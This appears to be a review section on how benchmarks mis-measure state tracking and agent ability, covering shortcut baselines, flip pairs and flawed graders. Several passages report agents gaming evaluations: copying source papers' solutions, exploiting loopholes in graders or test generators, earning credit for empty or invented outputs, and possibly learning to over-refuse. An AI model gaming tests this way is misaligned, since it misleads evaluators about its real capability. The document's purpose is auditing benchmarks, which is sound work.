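*The Right Fact, the Wrong Decision* (Pan and Chen, 2026) uses this method in SciValidityBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell when a true research finding is fit for a particular use. In one kind of item, a researcher fixes the analysis plan at event 4 and first looks at the outcome at event 6, so the analysis can count as confirmatory. In the paired item, the researcher first looks at the outcome at event 2, before fixing the plan, so the same analysis is only exploratory. Everything else stays the same, including the permitted answers. Pan and Chen call the two items a flip pair because the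 change should reverse the decision.

The benchmark has 64 task designs, each with ten random variations. Pan and Chen ran the pairs on four open models. In the condition shown here, a program had already worked out the governing facts from the history and listed them as plain records, so the models didn't have to.

| Model | Original item right | Both items right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 99.1% | 99.1% |
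| Gemma-3-12B | 90.3% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 69.2% | 44.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 60.9% | 32.7% |

Scoring by pairs barely changes the results for the two stronger models, but it reveals weaknesses in the other two. On the items about looking at the outcome too early, Mistral-7B got 51.2% of the originals right but only 1.3% of the pairs. It almost always gave the same answer regardless of the order of events, and that answer happened to be right about half the time.

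Some pairs in SciValidityBench change a detail that should not affect the answer, such as the money already spent on a project. These pairs catch models that react to irrelevant facts, but a model that always gives the same answer is also consistent on them. Phi-3.5-mini was perfectly consistent on these pairs but got both answers right in only half of them, so consistency is a poor substitute for checking each answer.

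A program had already worked out the state, so these pairs tested whether the models used a state they were given, not whether they tracked it. With the raw history, all four models scored between 50.0% and 51.2% on the items about looking too early. A model that always gave the same answer would score about that, but the main results don't include pairs for the raw histories, so they can't show whether the models did this.

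Pan and Chen also checked which piece of information each answer depended on. They damaged one decisive part of the compiled state, for example by deleting a record, and then tried two repairs. An exact repair restored the damaged part, and a matched repair made the same kind of edit somewhere irrelevant. If only the exact repair helps, the model was probably relying on the restored information. Activation patching uses the same logic, but here the researcher edits the input and needs no access to the model's internals.

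On average, accuracy was 18.6 percentage points higher after the exact repair than after the matched one. The difference was 26.9 points for Qwen3-14B, 32.8 for Gemma-3-12B, 15.0 for Mistral-7B and −0.3 for Phi-3.5-mini. It also varied widely between kinds of item. On items about selective reporting of results, the exact repair gave Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B no advantage, even though Qwen3-14B had answered every pair of that kind correctly. A repair test can therefore miss a dependence that a pair test reveals, perhaps because the model can reach the answer from other parts of the record.

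In 22 of the 64 designs, the compiled state contained a value spelled exactly like one of the permitted answers, so a model could have copied it. Pan and Chen recalculated their main result, the benefit of the compiled state over a generic graph of events, without those designs. The benefit shrank from 9.2–18.8 to 8.3–14.8 percentage points but remained for every model. Exact copying therefore can't explain the whole benefit, though the state could still contain close paraphrases of the answers.

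Groups can be larger than two. After the word-frequency result, Chen and colleagues built 40 families of four items. Within each family, the request stayed the same and only its relation to the stored history changed, so that each of the four actions was right once. Their two main models, with and without an instruction to write out the state, got between 44% and 58% of single items right but only 0% to 5% of complete families. One reason is that both models rarely chose "ask" when it was the right action, which was enough to fail most families. Higher accuracy on the other three actions hid this weakness in the single-item average.

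For shuffled-object tasks, the easiest pair of test items to write uses the same updates but swaps the order of two in a way that changes the correct answer. Any method that ignores order gives both items the same answer, so it gets at most one right.

### Running the shortcuts before release

A designer can turn each suspected shortcut into a short program, run it on the draft test, and rewrite the items if the program does well. *ExBind* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) made this a condition for accepting items. The benchmark asks a model to pick out an element of a web page, drawing, graph or table, such as the status cell for the project that Team B owns. This doesn't involve state tracking, but the checks would work equally well for shuffles.

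For the 240 items in the more demanding part of the benchmark, Wang and colleagues required that:

- each item had exactly one right answer
- a program with access to the underlying structure found that answer every time
- the instruction didn't contain the answer's identifier
- a rule that matched words in the instruction to words in the candidates failed
- a rule that looked only at the type of each candidate failed
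- the right answer didn't always appear at the same place in the list

The program with access to the structure scored 100%, which shows that the items are solvable. The word-matching and type rules both scored 0%, while random choice would score 16.7%. It would be safer for these rules to score at chance, because if a rule always picks a candidate and is always wrong, a model can use it to eliminate that candidate.

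The checks didn't remove the influence of candidate order. Wang and colleagues gave 120 of the table items to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that can also read images. It was right 85.7% of the time when the correct cell came first in the list and 22.2% when it came ninth. They then put the candidates in three other orders and changed nothing else. The number of right answers ranged from 63 to 77 across the four orders, and the model got 76 of the 120 items right in some orders and wrong in others. Varying the position of the right answer stops a model from scoring well by always picking the first candidate, but position can still affect which items it gets right. Testing each item in several orders shows this effect. A newer model, Qwen3-VL-4B, got all 120 right in the original order.

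The most useful baseline has some relevant information and lacks only the ability under test. For the boxes task, Kim and Schuster wrote one that assigns each box zero to three objects, chosen at random from those the text has mentioned with that box. Its guesses are plausible, but it doesn't track which objects are still there. A model that can't beat it has given little evidence of tracking. Murshed released the simple rules for StaleBench along with the data, so anyone who reports a score can compare it with the rules' scores.

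### One item, rewritten

Here is a first attempt at a test item. Five cups stand in the order A B C D E. Swap cups A and B, then cups C and D, then cups A and E. Where is cup A?

The right answer is position 5, but a last-mention rule also finds it. The last sentence puts A in E's place, and E began in position 5, so the rule can ignore the rest of the text.

The second draft names positions instead of cups and asks for the full order. It swaps positions 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, then 1 and 2 again, which turns A B C D E into A B D C E. Applying only the last update gives B A C D E, so the last-mention rule fails. But the order of these swaps doesn't affect the result, so a model can count how often each swap appears and apply only those with an odd count. That leaves one swap of positions 3 and 4, which gives the right answer.

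The third draft uses overlapping swaps: positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 1 and 5. The row goes from A B C D E to B A C D E, B C A D E, B C D A E and finally E C D A B. If the other options are four near misses, each one swap away from this answer, parity is enough to identify it, because four swaps make an even arrangement and only one option is even.

The final draft drops the options and adds a second version in which the middle two updates change places. The swaps in that version are positions 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 5, and the answer is E D A C B. The model gets credit only if it gives the full correct order in both versions.

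| Rule | First version (E C D A B) | Second version (E D A C B) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the given order and apply the swaps in numerical order | E C D A B, right | E C D A B, wrong |
| Apply only the last update | E B C D A, wrong | E B C D A, wrong |
| Work out parity and guess | right 1 time in 60 | right 1 time in 60 |

The order-blind rule gets the first version right by luck, so the item needs a second version with a different answer. Both versions have the same updates, last update and parity, so a model cannot use those features to determine that the answers differ.

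Four updates are too few for a test because a model may have seen many shuffles of that length. A generator can produce longer pairs in the same way, with random swaps and moves, even and odd totals, and the exchanged updates at different points in the sequence. If the exchange comes early, a model that follows only the last few updates will also fail. The generator should also confirm that the two final orders differ, because exchanging two swaps that share no position has no effect.

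No finite set of controls can exclude every shortcut, because a program could store the right answers to any finite list of items and give nonsense for everything else. Fresh random items make memorisation implausible, but each control still excludes only the shortcuts that someone thought of. A check for parity, for example, would have missed the partial fact that Zhang and Li's A4 networks used. Tang and colleagues wrote their box-removal tests only after they had studied how the models handled removals.

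Random sampling can provide some evidence against rules that nobody has thought of. A rule that gets 1% of a generator's possible items wrong has about a 5% chance of answering 300 random ones all correctly. A perfect score on 300 random items is therefore fairly good evidence that the model isn't using a rule that fails on more than 1% of the generator's items. It is no evidence about longer sequences or other wordings, which the generator never produces.

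## How agent benchmarks give credit without state tracking

Running a program that lacks the ability being tested is as useful for an agent benchmark as for a shuffled-cups task. On τ-bench, Zhu and colleagues ran the program that returned empty messages and another that output all the data.

| Program | Airline tasks passed | Retail tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38% | 6.0% |
| Outputs all the data | 40% | 9.6% |

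Neither program used the customer's request or tracked a booking. For comparison, an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks.

### Why an empty run passes

An agent that does nothing passes any task where the right response leaves the database unchanged and the agent's messages don't have to contain particular facts. In one task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking, see that the ticket is non-refundable, and refuse. The grader checks only that the database hasn't changed, so an agent that never looks up the booking also passes.

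The second program passes another 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks. These do require a fact, but the grader only searches the agent's messages for a matching string. When the string is something like "4", a dump of all the data is almost certain to contain it.

Repeated trials don't expose the problem. τ-bench reports pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. An ordinary agent's pass^k tends to fall as k grows, because it sometimes fails a task it has passed before. The empty program does the same thing every time, so it scores 38% for any k and tends to look better relative to ordinary agents as k grows.

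These figures apply to the version that Zhu and colleagues tested. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) examines a successor, τ²-bench, whose grader also compares whole databases on its 50 airline tasks. Such a comparison can't distinguish an agent that refuses a request from one that says nothing, but the share of tasks affected depends on the tasks and on any other checks. Anyone using a later release should therefore rerun the empty program.

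### What a score of 50% leaves open

The empty program passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks, so the other 31 need a database change or a required fact. An agent that passes 25 of the 50 could have passed as few as 6 of those 31 (19%), if it also passed all 19 that the empty program passes, or as many as 25 (81%), if it passed none of the 19.

In general, if s is the overall score, b is the share of tasks that the empty program passes, and p is the agent's success rate on those tasks, then its success rate on the rest is

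(s − bp) / (1 − b)

The overall score doesn't reveal p. All the agents in this table score 50%:

| Passed, of the 19 tasks an empty run passes | Passed, of the other 31 | Success rate on the other 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 6 | 19% |
| 15 | 10 | 32% |
| 10 | 15 | 48% |
| 5 | 20 | 65% |
| 0 | 25 | 81% |

Subtracting the baseline to get 12% does not give the agent's real score, because it assumes that the agent passed all 19 tasks the empty program passed, and it still divides by all 50 tasks when only the other 31 are relevant. A working agent can easily fail some of those 19. If a persistent customer talks it into cancelling a non-refundable ticket, the database changes and the agent fails a task it would have passed by doing nothing.

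Subtraction also leaves the ranking of agents unchanged, and that ranking may be wrong. An agent that passes 19 tasks in the first group and 6 in the second scores 50%, while one that passes 10 and 12 scores 44%, even though it passes twice as many of the tasks that require action. The GPT-4o agent scored 35% overall, so its success rate on the second group could be anywhere from 0% to 56%. Only results for each task can narrow ranges like this.

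Dropping the 19 tasks would be a mistake too, because a correct refusal may depend on the state. The agent has to know what kind of ticket the customer holds. In the retail half, where a pending order can be modified only once, it has to know whether someone has already modified the order. An agent that looks this up and then refuses has done relevant work, but an agent that says nothing gets the same credit. A better test would require the agent to give its reason for refusing and would pair each forbidden request with a nearly identical permitted one, so that an agent that always refuses would fail one request in each pair.

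### Credit for empty or invented results

Empty runs have earned credit in other benchmarks too. WebArena, which tests agents on copies of websites, includes tasks whose correct answer is "N/A", and its language-model grader accepts an empty reply to them. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this and other grading flaws raise WebArena scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for such problems in 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. For each run, a language model compared the benchmark's rules with the run's record, the submitted work and the grader's output. To report a misleading score, the model had to cite evidence that the benchmark had left a shortcut open and that the affected work had received credit. It also recorded whether the agent had used the shortcut deliberately, since a faulty grader can give credit even when the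 agent hasn't tried to exploit it. In one WildClawBench run, for example, an empty submission got full marks, and rescoring it with a check for valid output lowered its score from 1.00 to 0.

This case doesn't show how common the problem is. The audit found misleading scores in 6 of 105 WildClawBench runs, but the researchers had picked those runs because they looked suspicious. The audit also missed 9 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 honest solutions in a set of 53 hand-labelled runs from another benchmark.

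A grader can also give credit for the form of the work instead of its content. In ComtradeBench, an agent fetches trade records page by page, removes duplicates and summary rows, handles server errors, and submits a clean file. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited this benchmark, which they had built. An empty file with a tidy log scored 0.648 out of 1, and a file of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct file. The grader checked, for example, that the row count matched the one the agent reported, but never compared the records with the true ones.

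ComtradeBench had another flaw that bears more directly on state tracking. The scaffold, the ordinary program that connects the model to its tools, fetched every page, retried after errors, removed duplicates and submitted the file, so the scaffold kept track of which records had already arrived. A script with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100, against 97.5 for two frontier models.

Zhang and colleagues then handed these jobs to the model and graded the same runs in two ways, with the original grader and by comparison with the true records. The table gives average scores over five runs of one task:

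| Model | Scaffold does the work, original grader | Model does the work, original grader | Model does the work, true records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.987 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.987 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.987 | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.987 | 0.523 | 0.000 |

Both the grader and the scaffold needed fixing. The scaffold did the task for the models, so they all submitted the same correct file and would have scored the same under a better grader. With only the scaffold fixed, Llama-3.3-70B would have received more than half marks for files that contained no correct records. Its score of zero after both fixes doesn't prove that it lost track of the records, because it also had to write out the whole cleaned file, and a weak model can fail at that alone.

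Zhang and colleagues found that one model's score on τ-bench varied by as much as 0.267 across the four scaffolds that come with the benchmark. They used only 15 tasks per combination and ran each once, so much of that difference may be noise.

### Fitting a fixed test

When a benchmark's tasks and the method of generating them stay the same, a developer or an agent can fit the test instead of acquiring the ability. In one probe by Shao and colleagues, a program that relied on a regularity in the generated test cases scored 0.639, while a version that didn't scored 0.018. The submitted code looked ordinary, so a reader unfamiliar with the generator would probably have missed the shortcut.

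Agents can also pass by finding published answers. Shao and colleagues audited 494 passing runs on Frontier Science, a set of research problems, and found that 331 had misleading scores, mostly because the agent had found the source paper and copied its solution. On a smaller set of tasks, removing access to the source lowered the score by 0.447. The score was supposed to measure independent analysis rather than literature search, though that is also a useful skill.

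A customer-service benchmark is at risk when developers repeatedly tune a prompt on the same few dozen tasks. If doing nothing is right in 38% of them, the agent could learn to refuse often without checking bookings more carefully. New customers and databases would help, provided that the share of requests the agent should refuse also varies.

### Tools that report changes they didn't make

Final-state scoring depends on the tools working as described. Bellibatlu and colleagues compared the descriptions of 34 tools in four benchmarks with what the code did. Where they could run the tools, they recorded the state before and after each call. They confirmed seven faulty tools and one flaw in a grader.

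The clearest case is MedAgentBench, in which an agent works with simulated patient records. When the agent sends a request to add or change data, the benchmark checks the request's format and replies that it was "executed successfully", but leaves the records unchanged. The MedAgentBench paper describes this simplification, but the agent sees no mention of it.

The grader then treats the success message as evidence of the change. Half of the 300 tasks require a change. For 60 of these, the grader looks only at the messages exchanged. For the other 90, it also consults the live records, but it still judges the change from the messages. It never reads back a changed record, because the records stay the same throughout. The published success rates on these tasks, from 0% to 71.33%, therefore measure whether agents sent the right request. They can't show whether an agent tracks the effects of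 its own actions.

A tool can also accept an action that it should reject. In the phone-company part of τ²-bench, the tool that adds mobile data is supposed to work only on an active line, but that check was disabled in the code. Bellibatlu and colleagues changed the reference solutions to 1,120 tasks so that they suspended the line before adding data and restored it afterwards. The grader gave all 1,120 runs full marks. After the researchers repaired the tool, the grader failed all of them. With the faulty tool, an agent that had lost track of the line's status would get neither an error message nor a lower score.

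The researchers built those runs to trigger the fault. None of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers it, and nobody has measured how often real agents do, so the result isn't evidence that published τ²-bench scores are wrong.

In AgentDojo, which tests the security of agents, the researchers examined all 25 tools that change the state and found at least five that didn't match their descriptions. One is supposed to cancel a calendar event and remove it from view, but cancelled events still turn up in searches. An agent that checked the calendar afterwards might conclude that the cancellation had failed. The four benchmarks probably contain more faults than the audit found, because its automated checker missed most of the faults that the researchers planted to test it.

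In CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the grader for one type of attack searched a log for a particular command but didn't check that the command had run. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points.

### Successful runs marked as failures

Graders also reject correct work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma et al., 2026) re-examines 150 runs marked as failures by five benchmarks in which agents operate websites and desktop software through the screen. Two language models reviewed every run, including the screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 runs, including all 74 on which the models had disagreed.

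| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Task actually completed | Task impossible | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall figure is 10.4% to 22.0%. In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations but still failed. An OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. WorkArena, whose grader checks records in business software, had no detected errors, but with only 24 runs, its true error rate could be as high as about 14%.

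These are percentages of failures, not of all runs. If an agent scores 40% and 10.7% of its failures were really successes, the rate across the whole audit, correcting them would add 6.4 points to its score. The impossible tasks should count neither for nor against the agent. Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so their audit can't show how many passes were wrong or whether these benchmarks underrate agents overall.

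Some of these errors get worse with time. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section had broken because live websites had changed since the benchmark's release. The broken tasks lowered one agent's score on the section by 28 percentage points.

### What final-state scoring does well

Despite these flaws, checking the final state can catch errors that leave the form of a run unchanged. Zhang and colleagues fed a run that had passed τ-bench back to the official grader, which scored it 1.0. When they kept the form of the run the same but corrupted a database write or replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, the score fell to 0.0. The ComtradeBench grader had failed this kind of test.

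The final state is also better evidence than the agent's own account. *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 40 tasks in real calendar, email, notes and reminder applications, then inspected the applications. In 95.4% of the runs that didn't pass, the agent had failed to save something, saved only part of it, or put it in the wrong place. A grader that read only the agent's closing message could miss many of these errors.

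A grader can catch more errors when it checks more of the state. τ-bench checks the whole database, so it detects when an agent books the right flight but also alters someone else's reservation. WebArena and OSWorld check only the parts of the state that matter for the task, so they may miss such a change.

However, comparing the whole database with the reference can be too strict. Bellibatlu and colleagues added an unnecessary booking to six τ²-bench airline runs and then cancelled it. All six runs failed, even with a repaired cancellation tool, because the extra booking had already made the database differ from the reference.

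A final-state check can't show where an error occurred. Liang and colleagues give the example of a wrong calendar entry, which could result from a time-zone mistake, an unresolved clash, or a failure to reconcile two messages. A correct final state also doesn't mean that every step was sound. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), people judged 8.0% of the steps in successful τ²-bench runs to be incorrect.

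### Having models grade each step

Grading every step would in principle reveal where an agent lost track of the state, but human grading is slow and expensive. Fan and colleagues tested whether language models could grade the steps instead. They collected 1,000 runs on tasks from four benchmarks. Two experts independently labelled each of the 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or wrong, and agreed on 89.1% of them. Twenty models then labelled the same steps.

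The best model, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning turned on, matched the final human label on 81.6% of steps. It did worse at finding the first error, which it placed correctly in 65.8% of runs. That figure includes runs without any errors, where the judge only had to find nothing wrong. The average number of steps below is calculated from the paper's figures for successful and unsuccessful runs:

| Source of the tasks | Average steps per run | Steps labelled correctly | First error placed correctly |
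|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 4 | 75.8% | 70.4% |
| GAIA | 7 | 79.7% | 65.2% |
| BFCL | 10 | 81.8% | 64.0% |
| τ²-bench | 14 | 83.4% | 63.6% |

As the runs got longer, this model labelled more of the steps correctly but found the first error less often. This may be partly because the experts marked every later step that depended on an agent's mistake as wrong until the agent corrected it. A judge can therefore miss the first error, which is the step that matters for state tracking, and still label many later steps correctly.

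The table doesn't prove that length causes the difficulty, because the four sources also involve different kinds of work. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, also with reasoning on, located the first error more accurately on τ²-bench than on the shorter GAIA runs. Fan and colleagues found that first errors tended to come later in τ²-bench runs, often when the agent broke a policy or misunderstood a new request. A judge has to follow the conversation up to that error, so it needs some of the same ability it is grading.

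The best closed and open models both labelled too many steps as helpful and had the most trouble judging neutral steps. A lookup may seem pointless until the agent uses the result five steps later. Newer models may judge better, but anyone who uses one as a grader should still compare its labels with human labels on runs of the same length and kind. Caution is warranted because the two reviewers in the computer-use audit disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure in 74 of 150 runs.

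### Checking an existing benchmark

The audits suggest a procedure that someone with access to a benchmark's code can follow without building a new one.

1. **Run trivial agents and the reference solutions.** Include a program that does nothing, one that outputs all the data it can reach, and one that always refuses. Record which tasks each one passes, not just its total. The reference solutions should all pass, and any that fail point to broken tasks or graders. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA had published a result they counted as a trivial baseline, the score of a search engine.

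2. **Split the scores by the state changes required.** Count the changes in each reference solution and note whether a later action depends on an earlier change. Adding a bag and then choosing a meal are two changes, but neither affects the other. Modifying an order and then having to refuse a second modification is a dependent pair. Report tasks that need no change separately, and divide them into refusals and simple questions. If an agent does well on single changes and badly on dependent ones, its overall score hides a possible tracking problem, though longer tasks may also be harder for other reasons.

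3. **Verify what the tools write.** Save the state, call each tool, and compare the result with the tool's description. Try calls that the tool should reject as well as valid ones. Then give the grader a correct run, an empty one, and one with a single corrupted write. Only the correct run should pass, except on tasks where nothing should change.

4. **Read a random sample of passes and failures.** Passes reveal lucky or empty successes, and failures reveal valid solutions that the grader rejected. Two people should judge each run without seeing the other's verdict. If they read 50 passes and find no mistakes, the true rate of false passes could still be about 7%. A sample chosen because the runs look suspicious is good for finding faults but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

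5. **Report intervals for each group.** Passing 25 of 50 tasks gives a 95% interval of about 37% to 63%. If 15 of those passes come from the 31 tasks that an empty run fails, the success rate on that group is 48%, with an interval of 32% to 65%. Splitting the 31 into three groups would leave about ten tasks in each, and 5 passes out of 10 is compatible with anything from 24% to 76%. Repeated trials show how consistent an agent is, but they don't replace more tasks, because ten attempts at the same booking still test only one booking.

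Wide confidence intervals are likely to be the main obstacle to measuring state tracking. A benchmark with 50 tasks can expose a faulty grader, since one passing run in which the agent did nothing is enough to show the fault. But it may have too few tasks in which changes depend on earlier ones to measure how well an agent handles such changes.

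## Whether agent scores reflect knowledge of the current state

Repairing a benchmark's tasks, tools and grader makes its scores more trustworthy, but a high score doesn't establish that the agent knew the state it was acting on. To look for evidence of whether agents know the state, some researchers compare models' scores on state-tracking tests with their scores as agents. Others ask an agent, or a model that takes over partway through an agent's task, what it knows.

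### Seven updates, with and without written steps

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, tested 18 language models on problems in which three people start with 5 to 20 points each, then gain points, lose them or give some to one another. In one item, Leo and Carol start with 15 points each and James starts with 18. Carol gives Leo 2 points, Leo loses 2, and then Leo loses 3. The question is how many points Leo has, and the answer is 12.

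The core test has 60 such items, with three, five or seven updates. The model must reply with only the final number, in at most 16 tokens. It gets credit only if its reply contains exactly one whole number and that number is right. The updates stay in view, so the test comes close to measuring unaided tracking.

The models averaged 84.9% on separate items with a single update and 31.7% on the core items, where every model did worse. Accuracy on longer items from the same generator fell to 0.8% at 100 updates. From 50 updates on, no model got more than 2 of 20 items right.

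Some of the low scores have little to do with tracking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 out of 60 because every reply hit the 16-token limit. The model had apparently started working through the updates in writing despite the instruction. Claude Opus 4.5 hit the limit on 45 items and scored 14. With the same prompt and a 512-token limit, each model ended all 60 of its replies with the right number. Most of those replies still got no credit under the strict rule because they contained more than one number.

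Hou and colleagues compared several combinations of limit, instruction and scoring rule on the same 60 items:

| Instruction | Token limit | Number that counts | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the final number | 16 | the only one in the reply | 31.7% |
| Only the final number | 16 | the last one | 32.9% |
| Only the final number | 512 | the only one in the reply | 31.7% |
| Only the final number | 512 | the last one | 50.9% |
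| Think step by step, answer on the last line | 512 | the last one | 88.0% |

Raising the 16-token limit alone added 195 right answers under the last-number rule, and 191 of these came from the four models that had hit that limit on most items. Truncation doesn't explain the rest of the gain, because the other 14 models went from 38.7% of the core items right to 84.6% when the prompt asked for written steps. It also doesn't explain the failures on long sequences, since 326 of the 360 replies at 100 updates contained a single, wrong number.

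*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) also found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 could track state, especially when they reasoned in writing. An agent can usually write as it works, so 88.0% is probably a better guide than 31.7% to how well these models could track state as agents. But Hou and colleagues asked for written steps only on items with up to seven updates, and none of the 18 models is among today's most capable.

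### Adding up is enough

The order of the updates never affects the answer in the core test, so a model can solve every item by finding the lines that involve Leo and adding their changes to his starting points. Because this shallow solution works, the test can't show whether a model can combine updates whose order matters, such as swaps.

A model might fail because it can't add several numbers at once, and the single-update items don't rule this out. A closer control would give the model only Leo's starting points and the changes to them, written as a plain sum.

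Hou and colleagues ran a different control. In one set of items, each person in the question went through two changes. In a matched set, the same changes happened to other people, so the right answer was the starting value. Llama-3.3-70B got 53 of 60 right in the matched set but 4 of 60 in the first set. It could evidently find the right person and report a number, but it couldn't take two changes into account. GPT-5.2 got all 60 right in both sets. The averages (38% to 52% on the matched set, 23% to 29% on the first set) are harder to interpret because truncation caused most of the errors in the matched set.

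### Whether good trackers are good agents

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard ranks models by how well they call software functions, including in multi-step tasks where earlier calls change the state. Hou and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation to compare its December 2025 scores with scores from their own test. The correlation is based on how often both tests put the same model ahead when models are compared in pairs. It is 1 if the tests agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

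| Test | Leaderboard overall | Multi-turn tasks | Agentic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core items | 0.449 | 0.417 | 0.449 |
| Core items with written steps | 0.633 | 0.626 | 0.719 |
| One update | 0.716 | 0.740 | 0.687 |
| Updates that cancel out | 0.270 | 0.290 | 0.296 |

Models that tracked points well tended to rank higher on the leaderboard. But scores on one-step arithmetic, which involves no sequence to track, correlated more strongly with leaderboard results than scores on the core items did. These differences in correlation could be due to chance, since all three of their 95% intervals include zero. For the overall score, the interval runs from −0.661 to 0.094.

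The positive correlation is therefore poor evidence that the leaderboard measures state tracking. The 18 models range from one with 350 million parameters to GPT-5.2, and across that range scores on almost any two tests of ability will correlate to some extent. Eight of the models got every arithmetic item right, so that test mostly separates weak models from strong ones, and that alone may produce a high correlation with the leaderboard.

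These results don't show that the leaderboard is independent of tracking either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 got very low tracking scores because their replies were truncated, so those scores don't reflect what the models can do. Without Anthropic's models, the gap between the core items and arithmetic on the overall score nearly disappears, moving from −0.267 to 0.011. The core test also measures unaided tracking, which an agent that can take notes may not need.

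Similar evidence comes from a task in which order does matter. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* measures how many swaps among four objects a model can follow and compares this number with the model's time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. The correlation was 0.44 across 14 models without reasoning and 0.39 across 17 models with it. With only 14 models, a correlation of 0.44 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.8.

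The rest of the agent can also matter more than the model. In *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-4o-mini used a memory that retrieved the five best matches and answered 24% of state-tracking questions correctly, including none of those with five relevant changes. The same model averaged 57% with an agent that managed the memory. The samples were very small, but such a large difference would change any ranking based on the model alone.

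A better comparison would use models of similar general ability, tracking items in which order matters, and agent tasks in which later actions depend on earlier changes. It would also let the models take notes in both tests or in neither.

### Questioning agents after they act

In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked agents about the world they had just worked in. Their method, Task2Quiz, uses text games where an agent moves between rooms, opens containers and matches keys to locks. In each of 30 game worlds, which have 3 to 20 rooms, the agent attempts a set of tasks and then answers questions such as where the apple is, which key fits a lock or whether a box is locked. The worlds have 224 tasks and 1,967 questions in total.

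A program knows the true layout and has a log of what the agent did. If the agent never had the chance to learn a fact, the right answer is that the question is unanswerable. These are the results for agents that kept their full history in view:

| Model | Tasks completed | Quiz answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.8% | 54.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2% | 52.4% |
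| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% | 58.6% |

The model that completed the fewest tasks did best on the quiz, and the one that completed the most did worst. Adding the A-MEM memory system to Qwen3-32B lowered its task score to 18.3% but raised its quiz score to 60.3%, the highest of any combination. Liu, Yuan and colleagues conclude that task completion is a poor measure of how well an agent understands its environment.

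The scoring rule may have produced part of this result. An agent that fails early sees less of the world, so "unanswerable" is the right answer to more of its questions. In principle, a program that never left the first room and always answered "unanswerable" could do very well. The main results don't include such a program or any other guessing baseline, so it's unclear how much knowledge a score of 58.6% represents. Reporting scores for answerable and unanswerable questions separately would settle this.

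The agents' weakest answers were mostly about hidden properties, such as whether a box was locked. Liu, Yuan and colleagues attribute these answers to a lack of exploration. But under the same rule, an agent that hadn't tried the box could still get full marks by recognising that it didn't know, so some of the errors may come from confident guesses.

### What an efficient agent can ignore

A more basic objection to judging agents by such a quiz is that completing a task efficiently doesn't require knowing the whole environment. An agent sent to fetch an apple needs to know where the apple is and how to get there. Checking whether a chest in another room is locked would waste steps. An airline agent needs the customer's booking and the relevant rules, not the other 1,999 reservations in the database.

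Liu, Yuan and colleagues accept that agents have an incentive to finish in as few interactions as possible. They tried to reduce the problem by choosing tasks that together cover every reachable room and object. Even so, many of the questions are about the map, which doesn't change, and an agent may need only part of the map for any one task.

I think the objection is right that a low quiz score doesn't show that the agent completed its tasks by luck or by a shortcut. But the objection also limits the claims that a high task score can support, since an agent that learned only one route may fail when someone blocks that route.

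AutumnBench avoids the conflict between exploring and finishing a task by letting agents explore before it gives them a goal. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, built 43 small grid worlds with their own rules, such as plants that grow or hidden timers. An agent can act freely in a world and reset it as often as it likes. It then faces one of three tests, which makes 129 problems in all:

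- **Masked frames:** the agent watches a sequence with parts of the grid hidden and chooses the hidden contents of the last frame from six options.
- **Change detection:** one rule changes during the test, and the agent must find the moment when this first becomes visible.
- **Planning:** the agent must bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

The masked frames come closest to state tracking, because the agent must infer a state it can't see from the rules and the earlier actions. Guessing gives a score of one in six. In change detection, an agent acting at random triggered the change within 1,000 steps with an average probability of 0.80, but it would still have to identify when the change occurred.

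Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. People did better than the models on all three tests. They also used resets much more, perhaps to test their guesses about the rules. Claude 4 Sonnet never used a reset in 31 of the 43 worlds.

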